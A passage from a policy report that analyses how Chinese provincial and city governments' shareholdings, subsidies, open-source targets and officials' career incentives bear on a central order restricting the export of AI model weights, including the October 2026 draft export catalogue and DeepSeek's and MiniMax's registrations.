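Zhejiang's provincial government invested in DeepSeek indirectly, through the private investment firm Monolith (砺思资本). A provincial fund contributed roughly 200 million yuan to the Monolith fund that joined DeepSeek's first round and holds about 6.9% of that fund, according to 投中网's *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局* (2026). Three provincial funds then committed 1.5 billion yuan to a second Monolith fund, which raised 7.52 billion. 投中网 cautions that public documents do not prove that all of the 1.5 billion went to DeepSeek. Most of it probably did, because the second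 fund appears on the register with a stake that cost about 7.5 billion yuan, nearly everything it had raised.

If so, Zhejiang owns about 0.3% of DeepSeek. It holds this stake through a manager that owns part of a partnership Liang controls, and it has no vote. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) confirms that the second round kept investors' money separate from voting rights. Liang still holds about 67.4% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026). That is just over the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires for the largest decisions, such as changing the articles of association.

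Zhejiang had little leverage to ask DeepSeek for more because investors were queuing to get in. Those who tried to negotiate better terms were told there was no room for discussion, according to 科创板日报, and DeepSeek vetted the funds' backers and turned at least one down. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

Calling DeepSeek "partially state-owned" is therefore correct but easy to misread. The state owns about 5% of the company, mostly through national companies, and the national AI fund is the only outside investor known to have voting rights. I would expect these shareholders to side with the central government if it ordered DeepSeek to withhold weights, because the Party's central leadership appoints the heads of the largest state companies and so controls their careers as it does those of provincial governors.

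### What a minority shareholder can do

DeepSeek is an extreme case of a common arrangement. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. They found that the state, whether central or local, usually holds a minority stake in private AI firms and leaves daily management to the firms' executives, who are often the founders.

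The state influences larger decisions less visibly. It may have a board seat, which lets its representative see plans early and vote on strategy. It may also hold preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as a veto over a sale of the company.

Cheng and Lim's second finding is that local governments, as regulators, have some freedom in how they pursue the central government's goals. They mostly use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to get firms to comply, and they enforce rules selectively. Firms also help to shape the rules.

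These findings come mostly from an older generation of companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of state influence. For example, a vice-mayor's phone call to a company would not appear in its articles of association.

If the pattern holds for the newer labs, a city could not use its shares to make a lab publish or withhold a model. A board seat could give it early notice of a release, which it could share with the central government or keep to itself. Subsidies are more flexible, because a city that wanted to help the central government could threaten to cut off funding to a lab that published without permission, or compensate one that had agreed to wait. Local money might then make a central order easier to enforce, which an argument based only on local self-interest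 overlooks.

### Computing vouchers, offices, tax and jobs

Many firms prefer a city's help to its money. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Local governments also offer office space, faster logistics and some computing and telecoms capacity. Access to city and provincial leaders is often described as the most valuable benefit.

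Computing vouchers cover part of a firm's bill for renting chips from an approved data centre, at the city's expense. Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of AI subsidies in July 2025, including 600 million for computing vouchers. Hangzhou's 2024 measures for the AI industry provided for 250 million yuan of vouchers. Beijing has put more emphasis on supply, with a plan to expand the city's computing infrastructure between 2024 and 2027. All three cities also offer grants or housing help to attract skilled staff.

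These sums matter to a start-up with twenty employees but are small for a leading lab. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China in the autumn of 2026, according to 智东西. Shanghai's 600 million yuan would buy about 31 such servers, and Hangzhou's 250 million about 13. Vouchers pay for renting computing power rather than buying servers, so they cover more than this, but DeepSeek raised more than 170 times Shanghai's voucher budget in a single round.

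Shanghai is also trying to attract AI firms as tenants. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports that more than 150 large-model companies have moved into Mosu Space (模速空间), an AI incubator in the city's Xuhui District, and that the district has over 600 such companies. The incubator runs a computing "supermarket" where tenants can choose among 16 suppliers. The city has also set aside more than 700,000 square metres for AI firms in Zhangjiang, across the river. Zhangjiang Group, which develops the area, is one of the two Shanghai investors in Z.ai, so it is looking for tenants as well as a return on its shares.

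The labs pay little tax by a large city's standards. Z.ai had revenue of 312.4 million yuan in 2024 and 190.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to its draft prospectus, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange. Even if Beijing had collected a tenth of the 2024 revenue as tax, it would have received only about 31 million yuan. Z.ai has grown since, and its engineers pay income tax and rent flats, but a single lab is a minor employer in a city of more than 20 million people.

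A city may have more at stake in the hundreds of smaller firms. Many build products on models that they can download and adapt for free. If an order stopped labs from publishing weights anywhere, these firms would have to pay for access or use older models, and a city that had filled whole districts with such firms would have reason to object. Most of that objection would disappear if the order applied only to foreign users and Chinese firms could still get the weights. A city would therefore have good reason to bargain for this exemption while the central government was drafting the order.

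### What a fall in Z.ai's share price would cost Beijing

The Beijing AI fund's stake in Z.ai can be used to estimate one city's exposure. Z.ai's shares reached HK$131.5 on their first day of trading, 8 January 2026, valuing the company at HK$57.89 billion, according to China Daily (2026). The calculation below assumes that the fund still held the 1.49% it had in November 2024, and that the shares then fell by a fifth after a hypothetical order to withhold weights. One Hong Kong dollar was worth about 0.9 yuan.

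| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of Z.ai on its first day of trading | HK$57.89 billion |
| Value of a 1.49% stake | HK$863 million, or about 776 million yuan |
| Loss if the shares fell by a fifth | HK$173 million, or about 155 million yuan |
| Beijing's general budget revenue in 2024 | About 637 billion yuan |
| Loss as a share of that revenue | About 0.024% |

The city collects that much in a little over two hours. The actual loss at this share price would probably be smaller, because later funding rounds and the listing reduced the fund's percentage, and other investors may own part of the fund. On the other hand, the fund may have kept shares from its earlier investment, and Z.ai's share price has changed a lot since January. Even if the company were worth ten times as much, the loss would be about 1.6 billion yuan, less than the city's revenue for a day.

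The fund may also have sold its shares. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell sharply in 2026, partly because early investors became free to sell, as 智东西 notes. Hong Kong does not require shareholders with less than 5% of a company to disclose sales, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the city still holds any shares.

A stake of this size is too small to influence a city government as large as Beijing's on financial grounds, but it might influence particular people. A fund manager would have to explain a loss of 155 million yuan however large the city's budget is, and a district company with a large holding in one lab is more exposed to losses than the city is. Such managers and companies can ask their superiors to object, but they cannot exempt a lab themselves.

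The shares also might not fall if the government ordered labs to withhold weights. Z.ai's draft prospectus lists its open-source strategy as a strength, because free models attract developers who may later become customers. But an order that covered every Chinese lab would also remove a free alternative to Z.ai's paid service, which some investors might welcome. A local fund that cared only about its return could therefore support the order.

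## Prestige, careers and local open-source targets

A city's shares in a lab are worth little compared with its budget, but its officials also care about their reputations, their next posts and their public targets. Some of those targets concern open source. Hangzhou has offered cash awards to developers of popular open models since 2024, and Beijing and Shanghai both announced plans to promote open source in December 2025. An order to withhold weights would require these governments to restrict open releases that they had told their own offices to encourage.

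### What the cities have promised

Hangzhou's awards come from the city government's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), a set of measures that took effect in August 2024. Up to ten firms could each receive 200,000 to 1 million yuan if their models ranked high in downloads and performance and the firms contributed a lot to the open-source community.

In April 2025 the city government published a draft plan to replace these measures (杭州市, 2025). It kept an award of up to 1 million yuan for as many as ten open-source projects, still based partly on downloads. It also proposed to turn ModelScope, a model-sharing site that Alibaba helped to found, into a leading international community, with new tools and datasets built around "open-source models such as DeepSeek and Tongyi Qianwen" (Tongyi Qianwen is Qwen's Chinese name). Officials would consider engineers' influence in major open-source communities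 when deciding who qualified for the city's talent schemes.

The city released the final plan in June 2025, with targets of two world-class foundation models and more than 25 industry models by the end of the year, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). The article does not mention the download awards. But draft measures from the city's Shangcheng District, *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施*, would offer up to 1 million yuan to any firm on the city's list of outstanding open-source model developers, which suggests the scheme continued in some form.

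The largest grants in Hangzhou's draft did not require developers to release their models' weights. The developer of a foundation model could receive up to 50 million yuan towards its training costs. The model had to be registered under national rules, and an outside evaluator had to rate its performance as internationally leading. The maximum grant was fifty times the maximum award for an open-source project, and the ratio was the same in Shangcheng's draft.

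Shanghai has set the most detailed targets. Under the city government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), it aims to have "one to two open-source communities with international influence", 100 commercial open-source companies, more than 200 high-quality projects and over 3 million developers by 2027. The plan encourages city-owned companies to treat open-source work as an important consideration in promotions and performance reviews. It also proposes lighter penalties, or none, for minor violations by open-source AI platforms and projects.

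Shanghai intended to launch China's first open-source platform for overseas users in 2026, Jin (2025) reported in *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users*. A ban on foreign downloads of Chinese weights would remove much of what the platform could offer.

The city of Beijing's targets for 2026 to 2028 include ten open-source projects with international influence, at least five of them world leaders, and 30 nationally prominent projects, at least ten of them in AI, according to *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用* (阳, 2025). The city also wants 100 industry models in practical use. It will pay part of the price when a commercial version of an open-source project meets a need in an important industry for the first time.

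| City | Document | What it promises for open source | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Draft AI plan, April 2025 | ModelScope as a leading international community; up to ten awards of up to 1 million yuan | End of 2027 |
| Shanghai | Open-source plan, December 2025 | 1–2 international communities, 100 companies, over 200 projects and over 3 million developers by 2027 | December 2028 |
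| Beijing | Open-source plan, December 2025 | 10 internationally influential projects and 30 national ones, at least 10 of the latter in AI | 2028 |

Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, also has its own policies. In May 2025 it announced 27 measures to build a trillion-yuan AI industry, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* (2025). The industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reported in August 2026 that Zhejiang had since issued a policy specifically on open source, as had Beijing and Shanghai.

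A city could meet most of these targets without publishing the weights of any large model, because "open source" in the plans also covers ordinary software, chip designs and robots. Shanghai wants better tools for RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors. The city also recognises open AI products, and its call for applications, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知* (2025), set the minimum at only 10,000 downloads, which a small model or a dataset could reach.

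An order covering only the most capable models would therefore do limited damage. Beijing might struggle to find five world-leading projects, and ModelScope would lose some of its best-known new models. If the order covered every model, all three cities would find it harder to meet their open-source targets, though software projects would still count toward them.

The cities' larger economic targets do not mention openness, and sales of closed models count towards them as well as sales built on open ones. The city of Beijing wants its core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to 王 (2026) in China City News. Shanghai aims to expand its software industry from 2.1 trillion yuan in 2025 to 4 trillion in 2030, according to its August 2026 plan for the industry. Hangzhou wanted more than 390 billion yuan of core AI revenue in 2025 and reached 460 billion, up 23.1% on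 the year before, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches global AI open-source competition with generous prize pool* (2026).

The open-source targets also depend on central approval. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), the State Council called for a flourishing open-source AI ecosystem, and Shanghai presents its plan as carrying out national policy. Under a clause in Hangzhou's draft, the city's policy changes whenever a higher level of government changes its own, so a Hangzhou official who stopped rewarding downloads on the centre's instructions would be complying with the draft.

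The targets would be more useful to a city while the central government was still drafting an order. Shanghai could then ask for time or an exception on the grounds that it had recruited developers and planned an overseas platform because the State Council wanted more open source.

### How the cities celebrate their labs

DeepSeek became famous around the world in January 2025 with its open-weight model R1. Chinese media soon grouped it with five other young Hangzhou companies as the "six little dragons". Of the others, Unitree and Deep Robotics make robots, Game Science makes video games, BrainCo makes devices that read brain signals, and Manycore makes 3D design software.

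The success of Hangzhou's companies embarrassed other cities. In February 2025 a news outlet belonging to the Party newspaper of neighbouring Jiangsu province ran commentaries on why Nanjing, the provincial capital, had not produced such companies. Nanjing has more leading universities than Hangzhou, so it could not easily blame a shortage of talent. Commentators elsewhere asked the same question about their own cities. A popular explanation was that Hangzhou's officials helped start-ups and otherwise left them alone.

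Hangzhou has made that reputation part of its policy. In the 2025 draft, it promises not to disturb companies without cause and to respond whenever they ask for help. Stopping DeepSeek from publishing a model would damage that reputation, even if the order came from the central government. But the city could blame the central government, and other Chinese cities would have to enforce the same rule.

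The city's prestige also depends on much more than open weights. Of the six companies, only DeepSeek is famous mainly for publishing them. By January 2026, Zhejiang had a list of 96 "new little dragons", according to the provincial Party newspaper, Zhejiang Daily (郑, 2026). With so many companies on the list, most probably do not develop large language models.

Hangzhou, however, presents itself as better at open source than other cities. On 21 July 2026, a local open-source AI foundation launched an international contest there with 5 million yuan in prizes, four days after Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *世界人工智能开源大赛启动 杭州500万"悬赏"全球AI开发者* (沈, 2026) described the contest as a response to Xi's speech and Hangzhou as the most representative example of Chinese openness.

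沈 also put Qwen's downloads at more than 1 billion by January 2026. That same month, the city's website gave the figure as 700 million in *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). The two counts may cover different download sites. The city now advertises download figures.

The centre also promotes open-source AI. An industry ministry official said in July 2026 that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). In April the People's Daily, the central Party newspaper, had praised Hangzhou in Dou's *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation* (2026). Such praise helps local leaders because their superiors read it, but it would stop helping if those superiors came to see open weights as a danger.

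Shanghai gains prestige mainly as a host. It has held the World AI Conference since 2018, and in July 2026 Xi gave the keynote there for the first time. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues list Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia among the founders and note that no major Western democracy joined.

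Shanghai hosts WAICO, which gives it an interest in models from other cities. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the development bank that China founded a decade earlier, and argue that access to models plays the role in WAICO that loans played in the bank. Kimi K3, the model that attracted the most attention during the conference, came from Moonshot in Beijing. Chatham House expects limits on foreign downloads to make Chinese models less appealing. WAICO would then have less to offer its members.

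Shanghai would still have the headquarters, the conference and WAICO's training programmes. It owes much of this status to the centre, whose foreign minister signed the agreement, so it has to be careful about opposing the centre in public. It could more safely ask for an exception that let WAICO's members keep downloading Chinese weights, since that would help Xi keep his own promises.

### Does promotion depend on growth?

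Local leaders also have careers to think about. According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors consistently assess these leaders on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability. A famous lab is evidence of innovation, and if it attracts other companies, it also helps create jobs and expand the tax base.

Many economists believe that such assessments created a promotion tournament, in which local leaders compete for higher office through measured results, above all economic growth. Because there are few posts at the next level up, a mayor whose city grows by 6% has reason to worry if neighbouring cities grow by 8%.

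*Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, provided early evidence that provincial leaders in China were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose office, when their provinces' economies grew faster. The study covered 254 Party secretaries and governors in 28 provinces between 1979 and 1995. Average growth over a leader's time in office had a stronger effect than growth in any one year, as one would expect if superiors were trying to judge ability rather than luck.

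But the Party did not assign leaders to provinces at random. If top leaders sent their favourites to provinces that were already growing quickly and later promoted them because they were favourites, the data would look much the same.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu tested the theory against political connections in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They built a database of careers in the Central Committee, the body of several hundred senior officials from which the top leadership comes. The Party does not publish a full ranking of the committee's members, but it lists the non-voting alternates in order of the votes they received. From this and other partial information, the three researchers estimated each member's rank after the Party congresses from 1982 to 2002.

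"Getting Ahead in the Communist Party" found no evidence that economic growth improved an official's rank at any of the post-reform party congresses it studied. Ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue collection all helped. Closed labs pay tax too, so a leader who wanted to impress superiors with revenue would have no particular reason to defend open weights.

These results partly conflict with Li and Zhou's. Both studies concern people near the top, and they differ on how much economic growth helps those people advance. But the 2005 study examined whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office, while the 2012 study ranked members of the national elite, including many who had never run a province.

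*Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, offers a way to reconcile such findings. It covers Party secretaries and government heads of provinces, cities and counties between 1999 and 2007. Economic performance was most strongly linked to promotion in the counties and less strongly at higher levels. Landry, Lü and Duan argue that a capable but disloyal provincial leader might threaten the national leadership, but a similar county head cannot. In their view, the Party can therefore reward results in the counties, while loyalty matters more near the top.

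If this still holds, the officials with the strongest career reasons to protect a lab, such as the leaders of DeepSeek's home district, have the least power to do so. Growth probably matters much less to the prospects of the Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai.

Those two secretaries usually sit in the Politburo already, so their next promotion would be to its Standing Committee, the small group that leads the country. The top leadership decides who joins it. Being seen to obstruct a decision Xi cared about would be a serious risk, especially before the Party congress due in autumn 2027, when the leadership will next fill these seats.

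Li Qiang, for example, enforced Shanghai's two-month COVID-19 lockdown in the spring of 2022 as the city's Party secretary. Shanghai's output in the second quarter was 13.7% lower than a year earlier. That October Li became the second-ranking member of the Standing Committee, and in March 2023 premier. Li had been a close aide to Xi in Zhejiang in the 2000s, so the promotion fits Shih, Adolph and Liu's findings better than the tournament theory. This is only one case, but the lockdown reduced Shanghai's output far more than an order to withhold weights would.

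The studies may understate how far the tournament has weakened, because none of their data go past 2007. In December 2013, a year after Xi took power, the Party's Organization Department told officials to stop treating growth as the main measure of a local leader's work. Innovation has become more important since then, which could make a famous lab more valuable to a leader's career than the older data suggest. But superiors decide what counts as innovation, so if they ordered labs to withhold weights, they could also stop rewarding leaders for open releases.

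A tournament could even help the centre enforce such an order. If every city had to comply, Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou would all lose something, but none would fall far behind the others. A city that secretly let its lab keep publishing would gain an advantage, so rival cities would have a reason to report it.

### Which gains depend on open weights

A city could keep many of the benefits of a successful lab after the lab stopped publishing its models. The table sorts these benefits by how much an order to stop publishing all new models, both at home and abroad, would probably reduce them.

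| Gain | If labs withhold weights | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Mostly survives | Closed and open labs pay the same taxes, though lower sales would reduce them |
| Jobs at the lab | Mostly survive | The lab still has to train and run models |
| Jobs at firms that use open models | Partly at risk | These firms would have to pay for access or use older weights |
| Share value | Uncertain | Labs lose a form of advertising but also free competitors |
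| Online-service revenue | Uncertain at home, at risk abroad | Openness helps unfamiliar Chinese labs win foreign customers' trust |
| Developer following | Falls over time | Developers can keep the old weights but will want newer ones |
| Fame for openness | Falls over time | Past releases still count, but other countries' labs can overtake them |

A Chinese AI business can do well with closed models. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance, based in Beijing, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots. The city therefore already benefits from a large AI employer that does not publish its main models.

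But ByteDance had hundreds of millions of users and large advertising revenue before it built a chatbot. A young lab such as Moonshot had neither, and releasing free weights was a cheap way to attract attention. ByteDance's success suggests that the city of Beijing would keep most of its AI tax and jobs under an order, but it does not show that every smaller lab would do as well.

Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. The company kept its main model closed in 2024, then opened it after its managers concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a lab could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from online access. In a November 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, also said that a Chinese lab had to be open to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API".

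Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants earn little revenue in China, and that a growing share of the labs' income comes from abroad. An order could therefore reduce revenue as well as fame for labs like Z.ai. The loss would be smaller if foreign customers already trusted the labs by then, or had built their products around the labs' services.

In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba over this trade-off, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full while management put more emphasis on API revenue. Cheung and Wang, citing the Shanghai news site The Paper, add that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Their account is second-hand, and it is unclear how much the dispute had to do with his departure.

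In this account, the argument took place inside the company, and neither Hangzhou nor Zhejiang took part. Alibaba then opened its largest model in August and kept the next one closed in November. Lab leaders likewise told Graylin and colleagues in July that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision. Hangzhou has declared an interest in Qwen's openness, but if it tried to change Alibaba's decision, it did so privately. A city that accepts a company's commercial reasons for closing a model would find it hard to object when the central government wants one closed for security reasons.

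Hangzhou does have something to lose, because entrepreneurs there build on open models. ModelScope's workspace in the city houses 249 solo entrepreneurs, 95% of them working on AI, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). One of them, Li Guanghui, moved from Guangzhou and used AI to build a hotel-booking program alone in eight months. Hangzhou wants to attract many more people like Li. Its officials plan to add data services, application testing and open-source training through ModelScope, according to the Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026).

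Some of these entrepreneurs need weights that they can alter or run privately. Others could use a cheap API just as well, and the city could subsidise their bills. An order restricting only foreign downloads would spare almost all of them but hurt Hangzhou's worldwide download figures and Shanghai's plans for overseas users. Hangzhou's districts might therefore seek exceptions mainly for domestic developers, and Shanghai mainly for foreign ones.

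The loss of prestige would also take time to show. Cumulative downloads never fall, and people would keep downloading Qwen's existing models after Alibaba stopped publishing new ones, so Hangzhou could keep announcing record totals for a year or more. City leaders often move to another post after three or four years, so those who enforced the order might have left before developers lost interest in the city's models.

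## How a central rule on model weights reaches a lab

A province can protect a lab only if one of its own offices has a decision to make. That could happen under China's export rules, which govern technology leaving the country, or under its separate filing system for AI services offered to the Chinese public. Provinces have long had a role in both. In October 2026, however, the central government proposed extending the export rules to the largest AI models and told exporters to report directly to the Ministry of Commerce in the meantime.

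### The draft of 16 October 2026

The central government's main instrument is its export catalogue, a list of technologies whose export is prohibited or needs a licence. The commerce and science ministries jointly maintain the list, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. For example, the July 2025 edition prohibits the export of rare-earth refining technology and the method for making Xuan paper, which calligraphers use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of this edition, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

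On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

Only some of the AI entries concern models; others cover chip design and the connections inside large computing clusters. The table shows the entries that could affect a lab's weights. Its sources are the ministry's summary; *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item account of the annex by the website Token Runner; and two Chinese reports, Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) and Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster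 CCTV.

| Technology | Proposed status | What brings a model or system under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable large models | Restricted | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted | The training data, whatever the model's size |
| Models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | The training data, whatever the model's size |
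| Advanced AI agents | Restricted | Splitting a task into 20 steps, running 60 agents at once, using 200 tools |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The intended use |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | The function |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The function |

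The first entry matters most for the labs in this report, and a model needs to meet only one of its three tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, easily meets the second test but probably not the first, which is set at 10^26 training operations. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would need roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. With that much text, Kimi's main training run would have used less than a quarter of the 10^26 operations.

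A lab could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test would be harder to avoid because it covers any model in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. But rankings change from week to week and differ between evaluations. A model might be in the top ten at launch and drop out a month later, after competitors release better ones.

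Provinces may have some influence over the data entries. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. "Important data" is a wider class, and under the law both regions and ministries draw up detailed lists of what it includes. A province could therefore help decide whether a lab had trained on important data. The labs say little about their training data, and it is unclear whether any of the well-known open models would fall under either entry.

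### What the draft leaves alone

The ministries would not treat online access as an export. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in answers published with the announcement that the test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer sends questions to a model through an API, an app or a website, the model stays where it is. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would need a licence, though the company could get one automatically if it used its own overseas cloud or a similarly low-risk arrangement.

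The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. This is a little odd, because a model on a foreign phone has left China just as one on a foreign server has. The exclusion makes more sense as a commercial concession, because Chinese companies sell phones, cars and household devices that run small models.

The ministries' rules do not cover technology that is already public through open source or academic papers, so weights that a lab has already published are exempt. Nobody could recall those files anyway. A new release counts as an export if the model falls under a restricted entry, but the lab would get an automatic licence, which an office grants on filing without judging the individual case. The ministry described the intended result as "即报即出", roughly "file and go", and Xinhua carried the same assurance that evening. The spokesperson did not name the office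 that would issue these licences.

The proposals cover new open releases, as Token Runner points out, but treat them leniently. The ministries could later tighten that treatment without writing a new rule from scratch. English-language coverage sometimes blurred the difference between old and new releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) rightly reported that the proposals would cover models deployed overseas if they contained restricted technology, and that API access would be exempt, but a reader could easily conclude from this that open models were exempt too.

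The ministry promised members of WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, "more convenience and support" for technology exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. It gave no details, but Shanghai could cite this promise if the central government later tightened the rules.

### A model that contains a prohibited technology

An automatic licence would not help a lab whose model fell under a prohibited entry, because China grants licences only for restricted technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could not export prohibited technologies at all. For example, a lab that had trained a model on core data could not publish the weights, although it could probably still sell access online.

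The ban's effect on a general-purpose model that can write malicious code is harder to predict. Every strong coding model can do this to some extent, particularly once a user has removed its safeguards. Read narrowly, the ban covers only systems built to produce and disguise malware, which excludes ordinary chatbots. A broader reading is that any model able to produce and disguise malware contains the banned technology, so the lab may not publish it. The spokesperson justified the entry by citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said that China's security and humanity's could suffer if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained such technology. That concern would apply to any open model with the same ability.

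The narrow reading is more likely for now. The ministry said that the list was precise and limited, and that the great majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) likewise described the prohibited AI entries as concerning sensitive data and state uses. But the central government could later adopt the broad reading to stop a particular release, without amending the catalogue.

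### Who helped to write the draft

The ministries began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies. Some of these talks took place in July, when the Financial Times reported them, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, both of Dacheng, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some of the technical criteria for AI since the first version a few months earlier, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions.

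That is evidence of bargaining with companies, but neither the ministry nor Yuyuan Tantian mentions a province or city among those consulted. Local governments may still have made their views known, perhaps through the companies or in private letters to the ministries. Yuyuan Tantian was trying to calm fears that China was closing its doors, so it had a reason to stress how well the ministries had listened. Without the first version, outsiders cannot check how much the companies changed it or whether the ministries had wanted something stricter.

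Comments closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue when it checked the ministry's pages on 28 October. The ministries took about a year to finish an earlier revision, publishing a draft at the end of December 2022 and the final version in December 2023. They took about six months to adopt the battery technologies, which they proposed in January 2025 and adopted that July. At those speeds, the AI entries would take effect between about May and October 2027.

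### Registering with the ministry

One requirement in Announcement No. 48 took effect on the day the ministries published it. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone who wants to export one of the 40 technologies must first register on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform. No provincial office has to handle or approve the registration.

MOFCOM requires registration in three situations: when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the company that owns the technology. The ministry can add other situations by notice. An open release seems to count as licensing, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 permits anyone to use the model, including people outside China.

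The form suits a sale better than an open release. On it, a company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. A company posting weights on Hugging Face could not name a specific recipient, country or purpose, and the price would be zero. The ministry would still learn which company planned to release a model, and roughly when.

Registration differs from a licence because the announcement sets no waiting period and gives the ministry no express power to refuse. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, though they can ask the two ministries for advice. Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October also had to be registered, so signing a contract before that date did not exempt a lab.

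Under the draft's thresholds, Moonshot should have registered Kimi K3.1 Pro before the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November. No Beijing city office could have delayed the registration or used it to hide the release from the ministry, because the form did not pass through one.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The first known registrations came within a week. Late on 22 October, Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relayed a report by Yuyuan Tantian that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

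AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this "state approval". That is too strong if the two companies only did what the announcement required, because the ministry does not approve registrations. But state media presented the two companies as examples for other labs to follow, and a lab reading the coverage might reasonably take it as a sign that the central government was content with open releases.

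MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The registration covered models it had recently released and others it was about to release, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026). The ministry therefore knew about some of MiniMax's planned releases before the public did. Neither MiniMax nor the press named the models, so it is unclear whether they included M4, which the company launched in December.

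Less is known about DeepSeek, which did not immediately answer reporters' questions. Its registration may have covered a model, software or both. According to a 20 October report on Yicai's site, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run models. This could be the open release that Yuyuan Tantian meant.

The two registrations show that the channel works for labs that want to use it. DeepSeek is in Zhejiang and MiniMax is in Shanghai, and both companies finished registering within six days. Neither case shows what the ministry would do about a planned release it disliked.

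### The older route through the provinces

Licences will replace registration once the final catalogue takes effect. CSET notes that the catalogue does not cover how to get a licence. The procedure comes from the State Council's 2001 regulations on the import and export of technology and from measures that the commerce and science ministries issued in 2009.

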